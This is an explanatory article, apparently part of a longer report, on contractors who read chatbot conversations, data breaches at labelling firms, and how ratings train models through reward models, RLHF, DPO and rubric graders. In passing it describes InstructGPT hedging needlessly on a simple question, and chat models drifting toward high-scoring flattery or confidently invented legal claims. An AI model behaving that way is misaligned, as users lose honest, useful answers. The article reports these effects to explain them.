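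Meta didn't deny that contractors see personal information. Its spokesperson told Smith that the company has strict policies on access and instructs contractors how to handle any personal information "they may encounter". Meta also treats any unauthorised sharing or misuse as a violation of its data policies, so it can punish a contractor who copies a phone number, but only if someone notices the copying.

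Photos are harder to anonymise than text. Software can blank out a phone number and leave the rest of the message readable, but a rater judging a reply to "How do I look in this?" needs to see the picture, and blurring the face may make the task pointless. Faces are also easy to recognise. Many people use their real names and post photos of themselves on Facebook, so a first name and a selfie might be enough to find someone's profile.

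Companies have faced this problem before with voice recordings. In 2019, newspapers reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive recordings from Siri users, and that Amazon had thousands of people reviewing clips from Alexa. Microsoft's contractors heard the voices of children whose Xbox consoles had started recording by accident. Facebook paid contractors, who weren't told where the recordings came from, to transcribe audio chats. Facebook said the users had opted in, and it paused the practice. Chatbot users choose to send their messages, unlike the children recorded by accident. But a typed conversation can run for dozens of messages and include a life story, while a voice assistant usually records a short command.

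### Why useful context also identifies people

A Meta rater who sees a phone number immediately knows how to reach its owner, while a Project Lily rater usually has to put clues together to identify someone. The filter should have removed the easiest clues, but OpenAI sometimes adds others through the memory summary, which includes facts from the user's other chats. Meta's personalisation projects also deliberately give raters personal context.

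Both companies have a plausible reason to give raters personal information. As chatbots personalise more of their replies, raters need more of it to judge them. Suppose ChatGPT answers the tenant with "Since you work nights, you could send the letter by email." Without the memory summary, the rater can't tell whether ChatGPT remembered his shifts or invented them, or judge whether mentioning them was helpful or unsettling.

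The same facts narrow down who the user is. Leipzig has roughly 600,000 inhabitants. If one in a hundred is a nurse, 6,000 people fit the tenant's memory summary. If one nurse in fifty sings in a choir, 120 remain. If one in a hundred of those is getting divorced, about one person is left. The proportions are invented, and the calculation assumes that nurses are as likely as anyone else to sing or divorce. It only illustrates how a few ordinary facts can single out one person. A rater in another country would need a way to look these facts up, but one of the tenant's colleagues would recognise him immediately.

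A memory summary is especially revealing because it puts these facts together. The tenant may have mentioned the choir in March, his job in May and the divorce in August. Each conversation alone would fit hundreds or thousands of people. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, reports on researchers who use "algorithmic self-portrait" for the profile a chatbot builds from what users disclose in private conversations. The profile is meant to tailor replies to one person, so the details that make it useful also distinguish that person from others.

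OpenAI could reduce the risk and keep the benefit by showing raters only the remembered facts that a reply uses, so that a rater would see the night shifts but not the choir or the divorce. It could also replace "Leipzig" with "a German city", which is usually enough to judge advice about deposits. Raters would still need more information for some tasks, because they can't judge whether a reply was wrong to leave something out unless they know what the chatbot could have mentioned.

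The context doesn't benefit Mrs Keller, but it can harm her by making her easier to find. A landlady called Keller is hard to find in a country of more than 80 million people. It is easier once the memory summary gives her tenant's city, and easier still if he once asked ChatGPT for the best route to work from his street.

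## Which firms do the labelling, and how well do they guard the data?

The platforms Outlier and Alignerr recruited contractors who read users' chats for Meta, though few of those users would have heard of either platform. A conversation can pass through several organisations before it reaches a rater, and each of them has to keep it safe.

### The supply chain

The developer designs the task and pays a labelling firm to find raters, test them, pay them and check their work. The firm often finds raters through a platform with a different name, and it may hand part of the job to a subcontractor. The raters are often freelancers working from home.

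The contracts follow the same chain. The tenant has an agreement with the developer, the developer has one with the labelling firm, and the firm has one with any rater who sees the tenant's question about his €900 deposit. Mrs Keller has no agreement with any of them. If a rater tells a friend about her, the firm is best placed to punish the rater but will probably never find out.

Security also depends on who stores the text. A developer can let raters log in to its own system, so the labelling firm holds no copy of the conversations. Or it can send the conversations to the firm, which loads them into its own software. A break-in at the firm is much more dangerous in the second case. OpenAI allows for both arrangements, since its service providers may also store content. It describes them as "a select group of trusted service providers" but doesn't name them on that page.

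### The main firms and their customers

Scale AI and Labelbox, the company behind Alignerr, are two of the best-known labelling firms. Another is Mercor, a three-year-old startup worth $10 billion, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Press reports from 2025 connect Surge AI with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; Turing with OpenAI; and GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, with Google's Gemini.

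A labelling firm can work for an AI developer without its workers reading users' chats. Mercor, for example, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature, and a doctor who writes a difficult diagnostic problem for a model to solve never sees a user's conversation. The table therefore lists each firm's customers separately from the evidence that its workers read users' chats.

| Firm | Developers known to have used it | Evidence that its workers read real users' text |
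|---|---|---|
| **Scale AI (owns Outlier)** | OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI | Yes: customers' prompts for InstructGPT, and Meta chats according to contractors |
| **Labelbox (runs Alignerr)** | Meta | Yes, according to contractors on Meta's projects |
| **Sama** | Meta, OpenAI | Yes, according to workers who reviewed recordings from Meta's smart glasses |
| **Mercor** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Not established |
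| **Surge AI** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Not established |
| **Turing** | OpenAI | Not established |
| **GlobalLogic** | Google | Not established |

A practice described as "not established" may still happen. Google acknowledges that service providers review some Gemini chats, so at least one firm must be doing this work. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep the firms' names private, because hackers could use a published list to choose targets. But users who don't know which firm holds their conversations can't find out whether that firm has been hacked.

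### What can the usual safeguards prevent?

Confidentiality terms give a firm grounds to dismiss or sue a rater who talks. They probably deter most raters, who want to keep the work. They can't stop a hacker, and they have little effect on someone who expects not to get caught, as the leak to Cox illustrates.

Access logs record who opened which conversation and when. If a rater who normally opens 40 conversations a day suddenly opens 400, the log can trigger an alert. It can also help narrow down the suspects after a leak. But it can't show whether a rater who opened the tenant's conversation as an ordinary task remembers Mrs Keller's name.

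Locked-down tools can block copying, downloading and printing, but they can't stop or detect a rater photographing the screen with a phone. Preventing that requires keeping phones out of the room. Workers at Sama, a labelling firm in Nairobi, reported that it banned personal devices in its office to prevent leaks (Goreja, 2026, *Meta's AI glasses under scrutiny as workers flag users' private footage*). A firm can't enforce that rule in a freelancer's home. It could display the rater's ID faintly across the text to identify who took a photograph, but this helps only if the photograph becomes public.

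Training raters to protect user data works best against honest mistakes and does little to stop deliberate theft. A rater who understands the risk is less likely to paste a conversation into another chatbot or post it in a busy Slack channel.

The most dependable protection is to send the labelling firm less text, because nobody can photograph, remember or steal text that the firm never received. OpenAI says it shares the minimum content its providers need and gives people access only on a "need-to-know basis". But some tasks, such as Project Lily's memory summaries, need personal context, and the developer decides what the minimum is.

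### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left dozens of Google Docs open to the public. They contained private emails and confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI, and outsiders could edit some of the files (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had stopped people from publicly sharing documents on its systems.

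These were project files, and there is no sign that they included chatbot users' conversations. A link that works for anyone saves a firm from having to give each of its thousands of freelancers access to the instructions and withdraw it when they leave. A firm that takes this shortcut with its customers' secrets might also take it with their users' conversations, although developers may well impose stricter rules for those.

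### The break-in at Mercor

Mercor's security was breached through LiteLLM, a free, widely used tool that connects programs to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in the tool to collect passwords and other credentials, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

In a letter dated 25 June, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor told its contractors that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, though its own dates allow for up to a week of access. It had emailed contractors about the incident in early April but did not tell them which of their data the intruder had taken until late June, a delay it attributes to a careful review of the files. It hired outside investigators, tightened its security and offered the contractors two years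 of free credit monitoring.

It is uncertain how much data the intruders took. Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, according to The Record, while Nolan reports that it claimed up to four terabytes. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate such claims. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos in which Mercor's contractors, rather than users of ChatGPT or Claude, talked to Mercor's own AI systems.

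Nobody has confirmed that the intruders took users' conversations. Nolan mentions unconfirmed online reports that they may have accessed datasets belonging to Mercor's customers. Mercor wrote the June letter to tell contractors about their own data, so it can't settle the question. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Anthropic declined to comment.

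The leaked data may include screenshots of contractors' computers. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists computer screenshots and biometric data among the exposed material. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions. One lawsuit alleges that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims and calls them speculative.

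This kind of monitoring is common in remote work, and it could protect users by catching a rater who copies text into another program. But it also creates a second copy of whatever is on the screen. Suppose the software takes a screenshot every ten minutes and a rater spends twelve minutes on each conversation, as estimated earlier. The firm would then have at least one picture of part of every conversation. If the developer deleted the original, the picture would remain, along with any name in it that the filter had missed. It isn't known whether any of Mercor's screenshots show a user's conversation. A developer that keeps conversations on its own system to protect them would lose much of the benefit if the labelling firm takes screenshots.

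### Sama and Meta's smart glasses

In the third case, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported in late February 2026 that Sama's workers in Nairobi were reviewing recordings from Meta's AI glasses. The case involved no break-in or careless link. The glasses have a camera and microphones, and wearers can ask an assistant about what they see. Workers described videos of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. They also saw credit card numbers and financial documents, according to *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026).

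Most of the coverage focused on the videos, but Sama's staff also transcribed audio and assessed how AI tools responded to users. They probably judged exchanges between wearers and Meta's assistant, much as Project Lily's raters judge ChatGPT's replies. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which workers apparently saw conversations with an AI, and they saw them because Meta had hired Sama to review them. The reports don't describe recordings leaking to outsiders.

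Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, as its privacy policy explains, and that it filters the data first to protect privacy. Former Meta employees told the newspapers that software automatically blurs faces. The Kenyan workers said the blurring didn't always work, and a former Meta worker agreed that "the algorithms sometimes miss", especially in poor light. Since both described the same failure, it is probably real, though nobody has published how often it occurs.

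Two users sued Meta and the glasses' maker, Luxottica of America, on 4 March. They allege that the companies advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without disclosing that workers in Kenya would label the videos. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that an amended complaint on 31 August added people who had never worn the glasses but appeared in someone else's recordings. They are in much the same position as Mrs Keller. Gioino describes a case in which a pair of glasses on a bedside table recorded the owner's partner, who hadn't consented. The plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who agrees to be filmed can't have agreed to strangers overseas watching the footage, because Meta never told bystanders about it. Meta disputes the allegations, and nobody has proved them in court.

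Sama soon lost the work. On 16 April it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that the workers got six days' notice and presents them as having lost their jobs for talking. The order of events fits that reading but doesn't prove it, since Meta might equally have dropped Sama because it no longer trusted the company with the recordings.

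Sama began to liquidate in November and cited lawsuits in its letter to creditors (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Liquidation weakens contractual safeguards because the staff who would delete data as promised may have left, and anyone claiming damages may have to compete with other creditors. It isn't known whether Sama still held any of its clients' data when the liquidation began.

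### How working conditions affect confidentiality

High turnover increases the number of people who have seen private text. Suppose a labelling firm has 1,000 raters and replaces half of them every year. After three years, which is how long Google may keep a reviewed Gemini chat, 2,500 people will have had access, and the firm will have had to close 1,500 accounts on time. Former raters may still remember what they read, and they risk less by disclosing it than current raters do because the firm can no longer dismiss them.

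Raters on piece rates, who are paid for each finished task, lose money when they stop to report a privacy problem. For example, a rater who earns $3 per conversation and finishes five an hour would lose $1.50 by taking six minutes to report a phone number that the filter missed, whereas a rater on an hourly wage would lose nothing. This is an inference from incentives, not a measured effect, but it favours paying by the hour for work on real conversations, or at least paying for the reports.

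Low pay may also make a bribe more tempting. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan data workers as underpaid and reports that they have formed a Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions. Sama's workers said they disliked watching the videos but carried on to make ends meet. Higher pay doesn't prevent every leak, though, since prompts also leaked from the well-paid Project Lily.

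Workers' fear of being fired may weaken data protection more than low pay does. One of Sama's workers told the Swedish newspapers, "If you start asking questions, you are gone." The people watching the recordings were the first to see when the blurring failed, so Meta needed them to report it. Workers who expect to lose their jobs for asking questions are unlikely to do that. Strict confidentiality rules can make this worse, because they may stop raters from warning the public as well as from gossiping about users. Much of what users know about human review comes from workers who spoke to journalists anyway.

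Subcontracting also makes it harder for developers to learn of privacy failures. A rater who notices one normally tells the labelling firm, which then decides whether to tell the developer. If the developer's filter is at fault, the firm has to criticise a customer it may depend on, and if the firm itself is at fault, it risks losing the contract by reporting the problem. Developers could get around this by letting raters report privacy failures directly to them.

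## How do ratings change a model?

Developers usually turn raters' scores into comparisons between replies, then adjust the chat model's weights to make it more likely to write the kind of reply that raters preferred. Cox reports that OpenAI uses Project Lily's ratings to improve ChatGPT's replies, but the leaked documents don't state how the company uses the 1-to-7 scores. The tenant's deposit example therefore illustrates a standard method, which may differ from OpenAI's current one.

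### From scores to pairs

Suppose a rater scores four replies to the tenant. The reply that asks where the flat is gets a 6. The reply with the made-up fourteen-day deadline gets a 5. So does the sympathetic reply that claims to know how he feels, because this rater overlooks the rule against such claims. The flattering reply, which takes his side without asking about the scratch, gets a 2. Four replies form six pairs:

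| First reply | Second reply | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where the flat is | Made-up deadline | 6 and 5 | First preferred |
| Asks where the flat is | Claimed sympathy | 6 and 5 | First preferred |
| Asks where the flat is | Flattery | 6 and 2 | First preferred |
| Made-up deadline | Claimed sympathy | 5 and 5 | Tie |
| Made-up deadline | Flattery | 5 and 2 | First preferred |
| Claimed sympathy | Flattery | 5 and 2 | First preferred |

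The rater has produced five ordered pairs and one tie. Converting the scores to pairs loses some information, since a 6 against a 5 now counts as much as a 6 against a 2. But it also removes the difference between strict and lenient raters, because someone who scored every reply one point lower would produce the same pairs.

InstructGPT's raters also scored each reply from 1 to 7. They then ranked the replies, and OpenAI trained on the rankings, leaving out ties. Other developers keep ties. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which tests its reward model on data from the shopping company Shopee, lets that model score two replies as equally good.

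### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model gives each reply a single number, r. Developers commonly assume that the gap between two replies' numbers determines how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. The formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives 1.2 to the reply that asks where the flat is (A) and 0.4 to the one with the made-up deadline (B). The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is about 0.69.

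Training then compares the prediction with the rater's choice. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and for a pair in which the rater preferred A it is:

loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

Here the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs, and this pair pushes the two scores further apart. If the rater had preferred B, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or about 1.17. The pair would then have pushed the scores in the opposite direction, and more than twice as hard, because the prediction would have been further from the rater's choice.

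The predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability as 1.2 and 0.4, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The more raters disagree, the smaller the gap becomes. When 69 out of 100 raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8, and when 95 prefer A, it is lowest at about 2.9.

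The reward model learns what raters like, which can differ from what is true. This rater gave the reply with the made-up deadline a 5 and ranked it above the flattering reply. If many raters do the same, the reward model will learn to give high scores to confident statements about the law, whether or not they are correct.

### Training the chat model with the scores

With a reward model, the developer no longer needs a rater for every reply. The chat model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

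The method has a weakness. The reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those that raters judged, and the chat model can drift towards replies that score well for the wrong reasons. For instance, if raters often liked itemised lists, the chat model might start answering questions about grief with them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each reply, training tries to increase:

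reward − β × log(π(reply) / π₀(reply))

Here π(reply) is the probability that the model in training would write this reply, and π₀(reply) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over many replies is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model.

Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT. Suppose a 200-token reply earns a reward of 1.2, and training has made each token 5% more likely. The reply is then about 17,000 times more likely than before (1.05²⁰⁰). The natural logarithm of that is about 9.8, and multiplying it by β gives a penalty of about 0.2, which leaves a net reward of 1.0. The model can still change a lot, but only where the gain in the reward model's score outweighs the penalty.

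### What InstructGPT's ratings achieved

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps, starting with the example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked four to nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To build the reward model, OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (weights) and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score.

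The team first shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

The third step used 31,000 customer prompts without any human ratings. The chat model wrote about 256,000 replies to them, roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored each reply. A customer's prompt could therefore help train the model even if no rater judged a reply to it.

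Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's and found fewer invented facts in them. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the researchers told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic replies, but it did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. Training on the ratings took relatively little computing power, with the last step for the largest model using less than 2% of what had gone into GPT-3.

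The training also made some things worse. Scores fell on several public tests of reading and translation, and the team recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text back in. InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. A model that hedges this way might give the tenant a long answer that never tells him what to do.

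To check whether InstructGPT had simply learned the tastes of its 40 or so raters, the team hired others who had produced none of the training data. The new raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that it hadn't just learned individual quirks. But they came from the same suppliers as the original raters, so the test can't show whether users in general would agree.

### Skipping the reward model

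Reinforcement learning is complicated and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a chat model on the rated pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of earning a high reward without drifting too far. For any reward, one can write down the model that would achieve this goal best. Turning that equation around gives the reward in terms of the model:

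r(reply) = β × log(π(reply) / π₀(reply)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very hard to calculate, but it is the same for both replies to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the term cancels out. If a rater preferred A to B, the loss becomes:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred reply 148 times more likely and the other one 20 times less likely, the logarithms of the ratios are about 5 and −3. Their difference is 8, which multiplied by 0.1 gives 0.8. The probability is then 0.69 and the loss is 0.37, as in the example with the reward model. The chat model in effect acts as its own reward model. Comparing it with the starting model also limits how far it drifts,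 as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In 58% of 272 responses, people preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to those of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so DPO was probably somewhat better in this test and at least wasn't worse.

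A drawback of DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of replies, which an earlier model may have written, whereas in reinforcement learning the chat model gets scores for its own latest replies, including any new kinds of mistake. DPO also trains the chat model directly on the rated replies, which could affect how much of their text it memorises.

### How developers use preferences now

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their current methods. In its update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists information from users and human trainers among its training data. Anthropic gives more detail in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5. The company works with "data work platforms" whose workers do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning".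 So outside workers compare replies for Anthropic, but neither document shows that they see users' conversations while doing so.

The chip maker Nvidia describes its Nemotron models in much more detail. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a large language model to act as the reward model. This model reads a conversation and two replies, describes each reply's strengths and weaknesses, and scores each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. It also compares the two replies on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

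During training, the reward model loses a point for every point by which its ratings differ from the human ratings. Suppose people gave two replies a 4 and a 2 and ranked the pair 2, while the reward model gave them a 5 and a 2 and ranked the pair 1. It would lose one point for the first score and one for the ranking. This method keeps the information about how much better one reply was, which is lost when pairs record only which reply was better.

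Part of the human data came from Arena, a public website where visitors enter prompts and compare two models' replies. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same collection, so a visitor's conversation could help train more than one model.

The chat model wrote 16 replies to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so Nvidia compared each reply only with the next one, and the last with the first, which took 16. Each reply came first in one comparison and second in another, in case the reward model favoured whichever reply came first. When the chat model began to write longer and longer reasoning before its answers, Nvidia added a small bonus for brevity, which cut the length by 30% without reducing accuracy.

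Preference training is now one stage among several. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, then a stage on software engineering, and finally RLHF, which is meant to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. Human preferences are useful here because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a reply to a worried tenant has the right tone. They are still in use, and Nvidia added newly collected preference data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

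### Written criteria and AI graders

Nemotron 3.5's reward model now scores a reply on several written criteria, together called a rubric, instead of giving it a single overall score. Nvidia averages the results. For the tenant's question, the criteria might be that the reply finds out where the flat is, avoids inventing legal rules, suggests a practical next step and makes no claim to human experience. An AI grader checks each criterion, and the reply's reward is the share it satisfies. The reply with the fourteen-day deadline would satisfy only the last criterion and score 0.25, even though the rater gave it a 5 out of 7.

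Criteria let a developer use one expert's knowledge many times. A tenancy lawyer could write the criterion about invented rules once, and the grader could apply it to thousands of replies. But the lawyer has to know the question, so someone may still need to read a real prompt or at least a description of it.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven criteria prepared by experts. During training, the average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. The AI grader cost about $12 for the whole run. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some problems with content and facts remained. A model's average score may therefore improve while its reliability improves only slightly.

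General criteria can also miss what people care about in a particular case. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested such criteria on pairs of long research reports that people had compared. Criteria that people had written for all reports predicted the preferred one little better than chance. A system that wrote criteria for each question predicted it correctly about 65% of the time, but still needed human comparisons to learn which criteria to write.

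In *Open Rubric System* (2026), an AI judge with refined criteria averaged 89.4 on tests of reward models, 5.1 points more than the best openly available model that gives a single score. The judge had no special training on preference pairs, while one of the single-score models had learned from 26 million of them. Good criteria may therefore replace a lot of preference data. But part of the judge's lead came from its size, since a much smaller version averaged 82.6.

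### How well do AI graders match people?

An AI grader is useful only if its judgements match people's, and small changes in its instructions can alter the result. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 simply which summary was better, it chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time. When the question also mentioned conciseness, the figure rose to 54%, closer to the human figure of 58%. GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did. The researchers needed the human judgements to tell which question made GPT-4 a better substitute for human raters.

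More recent studies report closer agreement between AI graders and people. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an AI grader agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 criteria. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers also report kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa here was 0.76, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. *ClawTrack* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports a kappa of 0.851 between its grader and human experts, nearly as high as the 0.874 among the experts. *RAR^2* (2026) reports more than 95% agreement between its training signal and experts.

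These figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ. Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. In *QUBRIC* (2026), AI graders agreed with people on 75–86% of 100 judgements, but the people could see the graders' verdicts and reasons before deciding. That probably raised agreement, since it's easy to accept a plausible explanation. A better check would hide the AI's verdict and reasons until the person had decided.

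Agreement tends to be lower where quality is a matter of taste or feeling. QUBRIC found that grading disagreement rose from 12.1% for the most closed questions to 17.6% for the most open ones, though the relationship was weak. *ComPASS* (2026) compared an AI grader with the average of three people on 100 samples from AI systems that offer social support. The correlation was 0.66 overall, where 1 would be a perfect match, and between 0.4 and 0.6 for safety and for fitting the user's preferences. This small study suggests that AI graders are least reliable for the personal conversations that users would least want a stranger to read.

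Giving an AI grader the same instructions as people doesn't always make its scores match theirs. For *Trace2Eval* (2026), two people independently scored the work of coding agents, and the researchers revised the criteria until the two scorers largely agreed. A third person then reviewed their scores and reasons to set the final reference scores. When the AI grader used the same criteria, its scores didn't match the human ones well enough, so the researchers wrote separate scoring points for it.

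*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that AI judges agreed more with one another, but no more with people, after their criteria were clarified without using human labels. A developer who checked only whether AI judges agreed could mistake a shared error for accuracy.

People make mistakes when checking work against criteria too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured how accurately people judged whether AI work met a given requirement. Hired annotators scored about 95% on both research reports and coding transcripts, while the study's internal annotators scored about 94% on the reports and 86% on the transcripts. The labelling took around 500 hours of skilled work, partly because some transcripts were 180 turns long.

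The number of human judgements matters for privacy. Several of these studies checked a grader with between 100 and 664 judgements, whereas InstructGPT's reward model needed rankings for 33,000 prompts. If a few hundred judgements were enough for ordinary chats, people would need to read far fewer conversations. But a company would have to repeat the check whenever the grader, the criteria or the users' requests changed.

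### Win rates and disagreement between raters

Developers also use the same comparisons to calculate win rates for evaluating models. Training and evaluation both use the Bradley-Terry formula, under which InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 between the two models' rewards. Raters often disagree, which is a problem for both training and evaluation.

The 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's training raters was close to that of other groups. The separately hired group agreed 77.3% of the time, and OpenAI's own researchers agreed about 73% of the time in an earlier project on summaries, so careless contractors alone don't explain the disagreement.

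Disagreement among raters limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If every comparison is equally hard and raters judge independently, 73% agreement means that each rater sides with the majority view about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A model that always predicted the majority view would then match an individual rater only about 84% of the time, and less if some comparisons are harder than others. InstructGPT's reward models matched raters from their training groups 72.4% of the time and other raters 69.6% of the time, so they had room to improve but could not have come close to 100%.

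Careless rating makes this worse. Suppose 90% of attentive raters would prefer one reply to another, but a fifth of the ratings are random clicks, of the kind one contractor admitted to Cox. The recorded preference falls to 82%. The reward model still scores the better reply higher, but the gap it learns between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5.

Rating errors also affect evaluation. If a new model's replies are better on 70% of prompts and raters recognise the better reply 84% of the time, the measured win rate is only about 64%. A smaller improvement could go undetected. The company could ask three raters to judge each pair and take the majority, which would be right about 93% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The measured win rate would then rise to about 67%.

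Raters can also disagree without either being wrong. One may want a warm reply to the tenant and another a short one, and both may be right about what they would want themselves. Ouyang and colleagues note that training on the average preference may be wrong when a reply mainly affects a minority, whose views might deserve more weight. Disagreement also limits AI graders. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites research on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where disagreement among physicians caps the score that any grader can achieve.

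Some developers leave disputed cases out. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with each of five AI judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and dropping the replies the judges disagreed on most did better than any judge alone on HealthBench and on a difficult science test. Dropping disputed replies probably removes a lot of noise, but if a developer did the same with human ratings, the model would learn least from the questions on which people hold different views.

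To save money, OpenAI paid only one rater per comparison for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. Users also have a reason to prefer this, because three raters would mean three strangers reading about the tenant's deposit and his landlady. But the company could use the same budget to have three times as many conversations rated by one person each, and then strangers would read more users' conversations.

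## What do users' own thumbs and reactions teach a model?

Users also judge replies, and a company can train on their reactions without paying a rater. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. The company infers implicit feedback from what users do next. If the tenant asks about his €900 deposit and then writes "No, I'm in Germany, try again", he shows that the first reply fell short, though he only wanted a better answer. He knows better than any rater what he meant, but he isn't a lawyer, so he may miss legal errors, and flattery may sway his judgement.

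### From a click to a reward

A user, unlike a rater, normally sees a single reply and either reacts or doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built a reward model from such reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest reply, and a label of 1 if the reply received a heart or 0 if it didn't. The reward model predicts the probability p of a heart. Its loss is −log p for a reply with a heart and −log(1 − p) for one without.

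About 0.1% of replies received a heart. Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in the training data, presumably because at the original rate a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". Their million examples included 100,000 hearts, and collecting that many at the original rate would take about 100 million replies.

They chose hearts because hearts best predicted whether people would come back. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using Meta AI in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and Meta benefits when users return, whether or not the replies were right.

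Training on reactions doesn't require raters, but people may still read the conversations. Han and colleagues, for example, manually reviewed examples that had received hearts to see what users liked. One click can also send a whole conversation into training despite an opt-out, as in the tenant's case.

### Who reacts, and to what?

A 0 in Meta's data can mean that the reply was bad, or that the user was satisfied and put the phone away. Users sent hearts mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and what Han and colleagues call "AI bonding", often as a friendly way to end a chat. The tenant is probably more likely to send a heart after a kind word about his operation than after a correct account of his lease.

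Written reactions, by contrast, contain more retries than praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% expressed praise, while 26.5% retried an earlier request and included some feedback. People who got what they wanted may have had no reason to write back.

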